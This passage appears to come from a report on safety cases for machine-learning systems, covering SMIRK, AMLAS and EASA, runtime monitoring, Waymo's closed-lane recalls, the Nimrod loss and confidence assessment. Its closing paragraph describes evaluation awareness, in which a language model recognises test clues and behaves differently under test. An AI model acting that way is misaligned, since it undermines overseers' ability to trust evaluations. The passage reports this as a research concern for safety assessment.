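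The likely reason is in the data specification. The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds objects like those in its training data well, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar object. The training data had no road workers, so the autoencoder sometimes treated one as an anomaly. This conflicts with the requirement that SMIRK recognise pedestrians whatever they look like. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a mistake in a single frame could stop it from braking for a real person.

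The system tests were unlikely to reveal this problem. Only four of the 25 scenarios included the road worker, and four successes are weak evidence against an error that affects about 4% of images. The 25 scenarios weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, 25 successes would show only that the failure rate was below about 11%.

The ODD and the data also describe different situations. The ODD and the data requirements both include people standing still, but the scripts that generated the images made everyone move at between 1 and 4 metres per second. At least three of the system tests had a standing pedestrian, and SMIRK stopped in time in all of them. These tests give some reassurance, but they can't cover every distance, angle and appearance. The car was also parked in all the generated images. This may not matter in a simulator, but a real camera on a moving car would shake and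 its images would blur.

The network also struggled with pedestrians at the edge of the image, missing them in about 22% of such images with the check on. Because these images are rare, the overall miss rate within 50 metres still appears comfortably within the 7% limit, but under the robustness requirements SMIRK must perform as required in every situation in the ODD. Borg and colleagues record the problem in a log of known errors and say they expected it.

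The SMIRK team had filled in every AMLAS pattern, so a completed pattern doesn't guarantee that its parts agree. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a prototype tool that builds the case automatically as a team adds documents. The tool could make a missing document obvious, but someone still has to notice when one document gives 1% and another gives 3%. The team made it possible to notice this by publishing everything, and few companies would do the same.

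### What SMIRK's authors say it does not show

Borg and colleagues say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They haven't systematically worked out how the safety case would apply to one, though they expect the data and deployment stages to change most. In earlier work, they found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in different simulators.

The simulated scenes vary little apart from the clouds, so they expose the network to few things that aren't pedestrians. All the simulated people have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a simpler one. More realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. The case also leaves out deliberate attacks and any interaction with the car's other driver-assistance systems.

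The check for unfamiliar objects also has limits. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but couldn't reliably detect the shapes. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, and the team switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres because it was unreliable there. It rejected all the shapes in the tests. But Borg and colleagues report no test of whether it would detect that the car had left its ODD, which a real car would need to do.

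### How AMLAS compares with EASA's process

AMLAS and EASA's W-shaped process cover much the same work. The table uses slightly shortened step names from EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021).

| AMLAS stage | Closest EASA steps | What AMLAS has that EASA lacks | What EASA has that AMLAS lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Subsystem requirements and design | An explicit claim linking the component to the safety of the system | Failure targets and assurance levels |
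| 2. Requirements | Management and verification of the component's requirements | An argument that the model's measures reflect the hazards | A duty to pass derived requirements to the safety assessment |
| 3. Data | Data management; independent data verification | An argument that the data requirements are sufficient | A second review of the data after the inference model passes its tests |
| 4. Learning | Learning process management; model training | An internal test set | A numerical bound on the generalisation gap |
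| 5. Verification | Learning process verification; independent learning verification | Verification data chosen to be difficult | A measure of coverage across pairs of ODD parameters |
| 6. Deployment | Model implementation; inference model verification and integration; subsystem requirements verification | An argument that the component is still safe once deployed | A check on each change made in converting the model |

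EASA and AMLAS fit together well because EASA asks for detailed evidence and AMLAS requires users to explain why that evidence is enough. AMLAS has no assurance levels, but users can add their own. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), a UDT talk by a Thales safety engineer, describes aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and making it stricter as people hand over more control. York's researchers wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts its six stages to reinforcement learning and keeps an argument pattern for each.

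The two methods conflict over the final test data. EASA wants the test set to be complete and representative of the ODD. Paterson and colleagues say verification data need not be complete or balanced, and should over-represent cases that are realistic but likely to cause trouble. The runway finder's team could satisfy both by estimating the finder's failure rate from a representative sample and using a separate set of difficult approaches to find faults.

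## How is the case kept true once the system is in service?

All the evidence so far covers the runway finder only up to its approval. A year later, the safety case can be wrong even if nobody made a mistake in writing it. An airport may repaint its runway, so that the network receives images unlike those in its test set. The company may retrain the network, so that the old test results are for a version no longer in use. Pilots who watched the runway closely in the simulator trial may come to trust the guidance and look mostly at the display. Each change weakens a different claim, and the team may not notice unless it has decided in advance what to monitor.

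### Monitors and recordings

The runway finder's monitor protects each flight by switching off doubtful guidance, and its log provides evidence about the safety case. One check can compare the declared conditions with the ODD, for example by calculating the sun's height from the time and the aircraft's position. Another can compare each image with the training images, which may catch conditions that nobody listed. If the log shows low sun on far more approaches than the team assumed in the case, the network will mislead pilots more often than they calculated, even though the network itself is no worse than before.

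A monitor can raise an alarm while the system is still safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a shift in the inputs may leave the system safe but invalidate the data used to set the monitor's threshold. If a new coating on the camera glass makes every image slightly unfamiliar, the network may still perform well, but the team no longer knows how many bad approaches the monitor misses.

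The team can use recordings to check whether the network's answers were right. Nobody marks runway corners during a flight, but the team can use the aircraft's track and a survey of the runway to work out afterwards where the corners should have appeared. It should keep a random sample of ordinary approaches as well as those that set off an alarm, because otherwise the recordings will leave out the mistakes the monitor missed.

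### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that crossing the threshold means the claim is false. A claim can still be false when the threshold hasn't been crossed.

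The runway finder's case includes the claim that at most 1 approach in 100 is misleading. The team could check recorded approaches in batches of 2,000 and set the threshold at 30 misleading approaches per batch. The count would exceed 30 only about 1% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 100, but about 94% of the time if the rate had doubled to 2 in 100.

This works because misleading approaches are fairly common. The claim about the whole system, at most one dangerous event in 10 million flight hours, is much harder to monitor. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, could be ten times worse than the target and still average only one such event per decade. UL 4600 therefore requires companies to track leading indicators as well as lagging ones, such as accident counts. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a safety mechanism, can reveal a problem before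 anyone is hurt.

After a violation, the company looks for the cause, then corrects the safety case, restricts the operation (by lowering speeds, closing off areas or grounding the fleet) or changes the system, including its training data. Ratiu and colleagues note that this can fail if the case has too many claims to cover or the response comes too late. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a loss occurs and no indicator lower in the argument gave a warning, the set of indicators has a gap.

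### Recalculating confidence on the runway

In a dynamic assurance case, software recalculates the confidence in a claim while the system is running. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, applied part of it to an unmanned aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the direction it is pointing, and a conventional controller steers. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline.

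The researchers built a second, simpler model to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. It divides the width of the runway into nine bands, seven of them within the 2-metre limit, and calculates a probability for each band from the camera image, the network's estimates, the aircraft's previous position and a check for unusual images. The confidence in the claim is the sum of the probabilities for the seven inner bands. The model also predicts two seconds ahead, a period based on how quickly the aircraft could leave the runway after crossing the limit.

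The claim no longer held if the model estimated a 30% or greater chance of being outside the limit. Engineers chose that threshold by judgement, to keep the aircraft on the runway while avoiding too many stops. The system used the results to command the aircraft to stop, slow down or continue.

The researchers compared the two models in a flight simulator. One version of the network had trained only in clear weather. Under an overcast sky at 12:15, it recognised 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the limit. The second model recognised 99% of them, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was inside the limit. In clear weather at 11:45, the network recognised 20% of the cases outside the limit and the second model recognised 80%, with false alarms in 2% of the cases inside it.

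These results are encouraging, but the threshold has a weakness. The model spreads its probabilities evenly when its inputs are unlike its data, which the researchers count as an advantage. An even spread over nine bands puts 2/9 of the probability, or 22%, outside the limit. That is below the 30% threshold, so the claim would still count as true when the model's output gave no information about where the aircraft was. A lower threshold would fix this but would stop the aircraft more often.

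Asaadi and colleagues recalculated a number during the run but did not change the written argument. They think people should revise the argument between missions, since its main purpose is to convince people.

### What followed

Later work connects these calculations to SPIs. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim three numbers that add up to 1. If *r* observations support the claim and *s* contradict it, then

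belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

One example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In development tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and almost no uncertainty. In simulated driving, the indicator checks ten video frames at a time. A frame counts against the claim if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

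A sudden rise in failures would hardly change a simple count. If five of the next ten frames were bad, the share of good results would fall only from 95.7% to 95.5%. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that immediately moves belief to disbelief at each violation, after which confidence recovers slowly. The resulting score is better at signalling problems, but it is a less accurate estimate of how often the network is right.

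The method also requires the true number of cones. A simulator can supply that number, but a car on a real road has no record of the cones it missed, so the team would need another source for the count, such as a second sensor or people who review recordings.

Herd and Heinemann describe Denney and Pai's complementary method from 2024, which uses counts from operation to update the failure probabilities of individual protections and then recalculates the overall risk. For the runway finder, a worse result for the monitor would automatically raise the estimated rate of dangerous landings. The calculation would still be wrong in low sun if it treated the protections as independent.

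### What the team must redo after a change

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* distinguishes updates that need only local checks from those that undermine several claims. If a new component keeps its agreed interface with the rest of the system, checking that component may be enough.

A retrained network is a hard case for this rule. It can accept the same images, produce the same kind of output and have the same average error, yet fail on different approaches from the old one. If the monitor happens to be bad at catching the new failures, the system is more dangerous even though the network passes all its own tests. For the runway finder, the work would divide roughly like this:

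| Change | What the team must redo | What may still stand |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | Data checks, all evidence about the network, and the monitor's tests on the new network's errors | Hazards, ODD and requirements |
| New weights from the same data | The same, apart from the data checks | Also the evidence about the data |
| New flight computer | The comparison with the trained model, and tests on the new computer | Evidence about the data and the trained model |
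| New camera | Data checks and tests with images from that camera, including the monitor's tests | Hazards and most requirements |
| Wider ODD | Hazards, data, and tests of the network, monitor and pilots in the added conditions | Results for the old conditions, if the network stays the same |
| Connection to an autopilot | Severity, assurance level and every claim that relies on the pilot | The network's measured error rates |

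The indicators may need to change too. UL 4600 requires companies to consider whether they do with each software update, and to link indicator data to the version that produced it. Otherwise, a year of good results from the old network could count in favour of the new one.

EASA does not yet accept systems that learn in service, which avoids the hardest version of this problem. If the runway finder adjusted its weights after every landing, each aircraft would soon have a different, untested network. The company can still collect recordings from its flights and retrain the network on the ground. This makes improvement slower, but it means the safety case covers a network that stays fixed in service.

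### Waymo's average and its closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, updates its software often and operates on public roads, so it has to keep renewing its safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company builds its case but doesn't include the case itself. The top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The argument covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving and the running of the service.

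*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a release. Each approval takes account of the hardware, software, ODD, locations and fleet size. One criterion compares predicted collision rates with those of human drivers. Another covers obedience to road rules, which Waymo can measure per mile or per encounter. According to the paper, a company needs both overall statistics and evidence about individual situations, and results after launch should confirm the predictions. The paper doesn't give the targets, so outsiders can't tell how often Waymo would accept a car entering a closed lane.

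According to Waymo (2025), the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's processes for managing the safety case and found that they followed industry guidance and an international standard. An audit like this checks how people write and maintain claims, but it can't establish that every claim is true.

Overall, Waymo's robotaxis have crashed much less often than human drivers. According to company figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

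Waymo's robotaxis had persistent trouble with closed freeway lanes. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025 and paused them nationwide the following May because of problems in construction zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that the company issued a recall in June after its vehicles had entered such zones at least 13 times. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November.

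On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. The interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways until Waymo had a fix, which it was still working on at the end of November.

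The statistics and the restriction are compatible. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. Freeway driving was also probably a small part of the total, since Waymo allowed it in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Even actual crashes in closed lanes might barely change the average. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 18. If closed lanes make up 0.1% of that distance, and Waymo's crash rate there is ten times the human average, those lanes would add about one crash. The overall reduction would then fall from 82% to 81%.

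A claim about closed lanes needs a different rate, the number of incidents per closed lane encountered. If Waymo's cars encountered 1,100 closed freeway lanes (an invented figure) during the weeks of the 11 incidents, they drove into 1 in 100 of them. That rate could be unacceptable however well the cars drive elsewhere, because people may be working in those lanes.

In UL 4600's terms, the crash statistics are a lagging indicator and the closed-lane entries are a leading one. California acted on the leading indicator by restricting the operation before anyone was hurt. The restriction leaves the evidence about ordinary streets largely intact. But the first round of corrections had already failed, so the claim that an update works needs its own indicator. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators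 are examining whether another update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed that update.

California's restriction will last until Waymo can show that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo can collect some of these because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. It will also be hard to draw them from the new encounters if Waymo changes the software before it has enough of them.

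## How much confidence can a safety case earn?

A company can keep its safety case up to date and still trust it too much, because the people who write and review it may all expect the system to turn out safe. Something like this happened with the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft whose safety case has become the standard example of how the method can fail.

### The Nimrod safety case

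On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. The government appointed the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

The safety case claimed that the aircraft was safe. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

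The case did list the hazard that destroyed XV230. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe. When the project team dealt with the outstanding hazards, it wrongly classed H73 as "Tolerable".

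Several people could have noticed the flaws in the Nimrod safety case. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards were still open. The project team didn't read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed. Many people also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But the aircraft had a history of fuel leaks during those years, and in November 2004 a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

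Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the accident, and he still calls safety cases "invaluable". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* is harsher, describing the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave partly supports this when he says military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by giving people a false sense of security. The Nimrod's safety case probably did make things worse in one respect, because a signed-off document gave everyone a reason to stop looking for hazards.

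He recommended replacing safety cases with short "risk cases", written in-house with a major role for operators. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases but rejected them. The military's manual on air system safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the term "safety case" but has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on lessons from the Nimrod.

### Confirmation bias

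Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the task of writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to argue for a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence that doesn't. A runway finder team that wants support for its claims will count good approaches rather than fly at sunset to find out how the system fails.

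*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists a second objection of Leveson's, that safety cases try to provide assurance after the fact. This is a good objection to a case written once the design is finished, but the method doesn't require waiting until then.

Confirmation bias is harder to answer. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, a post to a system safety mailing list, asks why the people who check designs in civil aviation wouldn't suffer from it just as badly. The question is fair, because a company working through a list of objectives also wants to finish it. But this shows only that the bias isn't unique to safety cases, and writing an argument for safety could still make it worse. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says that producing a case free of the bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The remedies can therefore only limit it.

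The most common remedy is independent review. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, and all 19 had used some form of review. Only five described checking step by step whether each set of supporting claims justified the claim above. A review can be limited to spelling and notation, and one participant thought the industry relied too much on peer review.

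Twelve of the 19 had used defeaters. One of them worked for a company that had already written a safety case for each release of its product. When the company first looked for reasons to doubt its own argument, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of which had no easy fix. This is one person's account of one product, but it suggests that the earlier cases had missed a lot.

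Resolving an individual defeater seems only to put the argument back where it was before anyone raised the doubt, though some people think that finding and answering it adds some confidence. When the runway finder's team drops the 20 test landings that leaked into training, the claim about the network is no stronger than if the leak had never happened. The search for defeaters as a whole can still add confidence if capable people looked hard and found little.

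The written assumptions that *Defeater Cards* asks for also let reviewers reopen a dismissed defeater when circumstances change. Suppose the runway finder's team accepts glare from wet runways as a residual doubt because its customers rarely land in those conditions. If the team then sells the system to an airline that flies mostly to rainy coastal airports, reviewers can see from the written assumption that they need to reconsider the glare.

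A stronger remedy is to make somebody argue the other side. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* manifesto recommends a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. Someone writing one for the Nimrod could have started with the fuel pipes next to a hot duct and the lack of any way to put out a fire. A countercase will probably work best when its writer gains something by succeeding, since it can become a formality as easily as a safety case can.

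### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody knows whether safety cases reduce accidents, or by how much. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work on safety cases at the University of York, call the evidence for their value weak in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*. They consider reports on large projects that used safety cases little more than detailed anecdotes. The main study of whether assurance cases work, done for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews.

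Comparisons between industries don't help much either. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement". Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation, so we can learn little about safety cases from a high accident rate there. The fall in British offshore accidents isn't conclusive either.

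A proper trial of whether safety cases prevent accidents would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of projects have a serious accident within five years, and safety cases cut this to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 900 projects with safety cases and 900 without. A trial would also be hard to arrange because companies keep most safety cases confidential, and no manager is likely to pay for assuring the same system twice.

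Habli and colleagues therefore propose studying the steps by which a safety case might help. One of their designs compares three ways of justifying airborne software: an explicit argument in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess engineers' understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for conventional braking software but prevents accidents in a system that taxis an aircraft by itself. If confirmed, this would be encouraging for the use of safety cases for learned systems.

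In Diemert and colleagues' interviews, 17 of 19 practitioners said that assessing confidence in a case had helped their projects, although three also described projects where it had done harm. The researchers recruited the practitioners from their own professional networks, and nobody compared their projects with other projects. Only six practitioners had used the results of an assessment to support a decision to put a system into service, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers, customers and others.

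All this makes safety cases worth trying for a new kind of system, but it doesn't justify trusting a system more simply because it has one.

### Three claims at 95%

If nobody can measure what safety cases achieve in general, an assessor might at least try to calculate how far to trust a particular one. The runway finder's case needs three claims about failure rates, one each for the network, the monitor and the pilots. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each. The chance that a given claim is false is 5%, so the chance that at least one of the three is false can't be more than

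5% + 5% + 5% = 15%

The assessor can therefore be at least 85% sure that all three are true, however the doubts are related. If the doubts are independent, the figure is 0.95³, or about 86%. If all three claims would be false in exactly the same circumstances, it is 95%.

The guaranteed confidence in a case falls quickly as the number of necessary claims grows. If the assessor is 95% sure of each claim, the guarantee is 50% with ten claims and zero with 20. To guarantee 95% with only three claims, the assessor would have to be more than 98% sure of each.

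Doubts about the assumptions have to be added to the sum as well. If the assessor is only 50% sure of the runway finder case's assumption about hard approaches, the guaranteed minimum confidence in the whole case falls from 85% to 35%.

These percentages describe how sure the assessor is, not how often the system fails. Being 85% sure that the system meets its target doesn't imply a 15% chance of an accident. The remaining 15% is the probability that the system misses its target, and the calculation doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a miss by a factor of a thousand.

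### Testing the formulas

Researchers have proposed more elaborate formulas, which weight the evidence and combine it step by step up the argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 of them for NASA. Five use Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of each claim from the probabilities of the claims it depends on. Six use theories that separate disbelief in a claim from lack of evidence, and one uses weighted averages.

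Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the published examples and succeeded for ten of the 12. They then changed the examples slightly, keeping the original weights where they could, to see whether the answers still made sense. For nine of the formulas, they found a case where the answer was implausible. The table shows four of these tests, the first two on the same formula.

| The change | A sensible response | What the formula did |
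|---|---|---|
| The evidence on one of 21 hazards goes from good to very bad | Support for the safety claim drops sharply | It fell from 0.80 to 0.77 |
| Analysts then count 19 of the other hazards as one, with the same system and evidence | No real change | It fell from 0.77 to 0.08 |
| Confidence that the hazard list is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.1% | Confidence in safety collapses | It fell from 90% to 86% |
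| The most frequent failure becomes the most severe instead of the least | The system looks far more dangerous | No change |

In the first test, the score for the bad evidence was 0.05. If these scores were ordinary probabilities, the chance that all 21 hazards were under control could be at most 5%, because a set of claims can't be more likely to all be true than the least likely of them. With this formula, good evidence about 20 hazards hid a serious problem with the other one. Graydon and Holloway found this kind of masking in six of the formulas.

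A formula may be right on average even if it fails in odd cases, but a serious problem with one hazard among many is hardly an odd case. Nobody had done the experiments needed to show good average performance. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different assessors get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system score about the same, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

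Few practitioners use these methods. Of Diemert and colleagues' 19 participants, two had applied one to a real system and 13 had a negative opinion of them. One reason is that the methods take a lot of work. For example, one needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above, and a real case can have about 500 elements. Another reason is that nobody knows how to use the result, such as whether a regulator should approve a system because the company has raised its confidence from 0.82 to 0.87. Some participants thought a number with no basis in reality was worse than no number, because people are used to trusting numbers in engineering.

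Herd and Heinemann's running score for a traffic-cone detector belongs to the same family of methods. It has the advantage of starting from counts of observed results instead of an expert's impression, but such scores need the same kind of testing once they are used to calculate confidence in an argument's higher-level claims.

### What Assurance 2.0 does instead

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* explains that Bloomfield and Rushby don't think a single measurement can capture confidence. Under Assurance 2.0, an assessor looks at a case from three perspectives. From the positive perspective, the assessor judges whether the argument is sound and the evidence strong enough. From the negative perspective, the assessor searches for defeaters, including countercases. The third perspective covers residual doubts, which somebody has to accept explicitly.

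Probability can still help judge individual pieces of evidence. One kind of "confirmation measure" compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the runway finder's network misled on 1 approach in 1,000, it would have a 67% chance of completing 400 approaches without misleading on any. If it misled on 1 in 50, the chance would be about 0.03%. Completing all 400 is therefore more than 2,000 times as likely at the lower rate, which makes it good evidence against the higher one.

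The Nimrod's 30 years of flying are much weaker evidence by this measure. Suppose the design flaw would cause a fire that destroyed one aircraft in the fleet every 50 years on average. The fleet would still have about a 55% chance of flying for 30 years without such a fire, compared with 100% for a fleet without the flaw. The record is therefore less than twice as likely without the flaw as with it, so it shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in the design very much.

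Assurance 2.0 also rules out the masking that Graydon and Holloway found, because strong evidence elsewhere can't make up for an open defeater. The defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, and according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, any probabilities attached to those claims become meaningless. Under this rule, the Nimrod's safety case would have been incomplete for as long as hazard H73 was open.

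The rule can also be awkward for a system in service. Any new doubt, trivial or alarming, removes support for the top claim, and the rule doesn't cover whether the operator should keep flying in the meantime. The same paper therefore discusses the order in which to investigate defeaters, so that a team can deal with the most significant first. The project team could also have satisfied the rule by accepting H73 as a residual doubt, which is more or less what it did when it called the hazard "Tolerable". Assurance 2.0 makes such a decision easier to see, but somebody still has to judge whether the decision is right.

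### The people who judge the case

If confidence depends on judgement, it matters whether two assessors would reach the same judgement. The closest thing to a measurement of this in Graydon and Holloway's survey is an experiment that Cyra and Górski ran with 31 master's students. The students saw how strong the supporting claims were, rated each conclusion on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the conclusions again. A typical student's second rating differed from the first by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument.

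That is a large difference for one person looking at the same short argument twice, and two people would presumably differ at least as much. But the participants were students, and experienced assessors might be more consistent. Nine of Diemert and colleagues' 19 participants did worry about subjectivity. Graydon and Holloway point out that agreement alone isn't enough, because assessors who always answered "medium" would agree perfectly but provide no useful information.

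Adler and Klaes note in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* that a standard leaves its argument implicit. A safety case makes the argument explicit, which should help an assessor. But challenging an argument takes different skills from checking documents. Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, who helped develop GSN, that the skills to challenge a case are too often missing. Haddon-Cave also quotes a former railway inspector who complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

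Judging a learned system's safety case takes an unusual mix of expertise. In the runway finder's case, a statistician might question the multiplication, a machine-learning engineer might know that glare confuses the network, and a pilot would know about being dazzled by a low sun. All three could miss the low-sun problem if they reviewed the case separately, so they need to discuss it together. Several of Diemert and colleagues' participants thought practitioners lacked guidance on judging a case, and one noted that engineering courses don't usually teach it.

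The assessor's employer matters too. QinetiQ was supposed to be independent, but its customer was the project team whose safety case it was reviewing. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices, and that cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. He proposed bringing the work in-house. The people doing it would then know the aircraft, but they may answer to the managers who want the safety case finished.

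It probably makes sense for people who know the system to write the case and for people whose income doesn't depend on the project to review it. A regulator may also charge the applicant a fee, but the applicant can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

### Language models as authors and critics

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so researchers have started using language models to help review them. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) turned rules for a good GSN case into prompts and asked several models to review cases. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 gave the best reviews. The models found and described some real problems, but sometimes invented others or made comments too general to be useful. The paper concluded that models can assist reviewers effectively. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to what a model could find today.

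A good test of a model as a reviewer would use safety cases with known faults. The published case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, already contains the mismatch between a required limit and the limit in the test report. Researchers could add other faults, such as a hidden claim in a strategy or a multiplication that ignores shared causes, and count how many the model finds. They should also count false alarms, because engineers who have to dismiss 50 of them may read later comments less carefully.

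Using the same model to write and review a case would weaken the review. If the model omits low sun when drafting the argument, it may well miss the omission when checking. A different model would help only if it missed different things, and the two may miss the same ones, just as two versions of a program can fail on the same inputs.

Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, and that this might not happen if software wrote them. The Nimrod's safety case took almost four years and still failed to make the right people think about a hot pipe. A language model could produce a similar set of documents in an afternoon, probably better written. Using a model as a critic is less risky, as long as the engineers have to answer its objections themselves.

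## Can a safety case be made for a general-purpose AI model?

The runway finder does one job, so its team can write down the conditions for that job (the ODD), list the ways the system could hurt someone, and check the training images against both lists. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or coding agent, can do very little of this.

People use the same model to draft letters, write software and plan experiments, often through another company's product, so there is no single task to write requirements for. An ODD would have to cover almost anything a person could type. The hazards depend on what the model can do, and Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover this after training instead of specifying it beforehand. New abilities can also appear later, when somebody connects the model to tools or trains it further. The runway finder's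 team can count the wet runways in its data, but nobody has written a requirement for what to count in a general-purpose model's training data, which are an enormous, mostly unsorted collection of text.

Lee and colleagues add two more problems. Many of the model's tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. And when a company builds on somebody else's model, the supplier may change it, leaving the company with a safety case for a version it no longer uses.

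Developers have mostly responded by arguing that the model won't cause a catastrophe, which is a narrower claim than that it is safe for every use. One influential paper defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

### When a model can recognise a test

The runway finder's team can rely on its test results only if the network processes test images like any others. A language model, however, may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an invented company or an unusually easy chance to misbehave, and a capable model may respond to them, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

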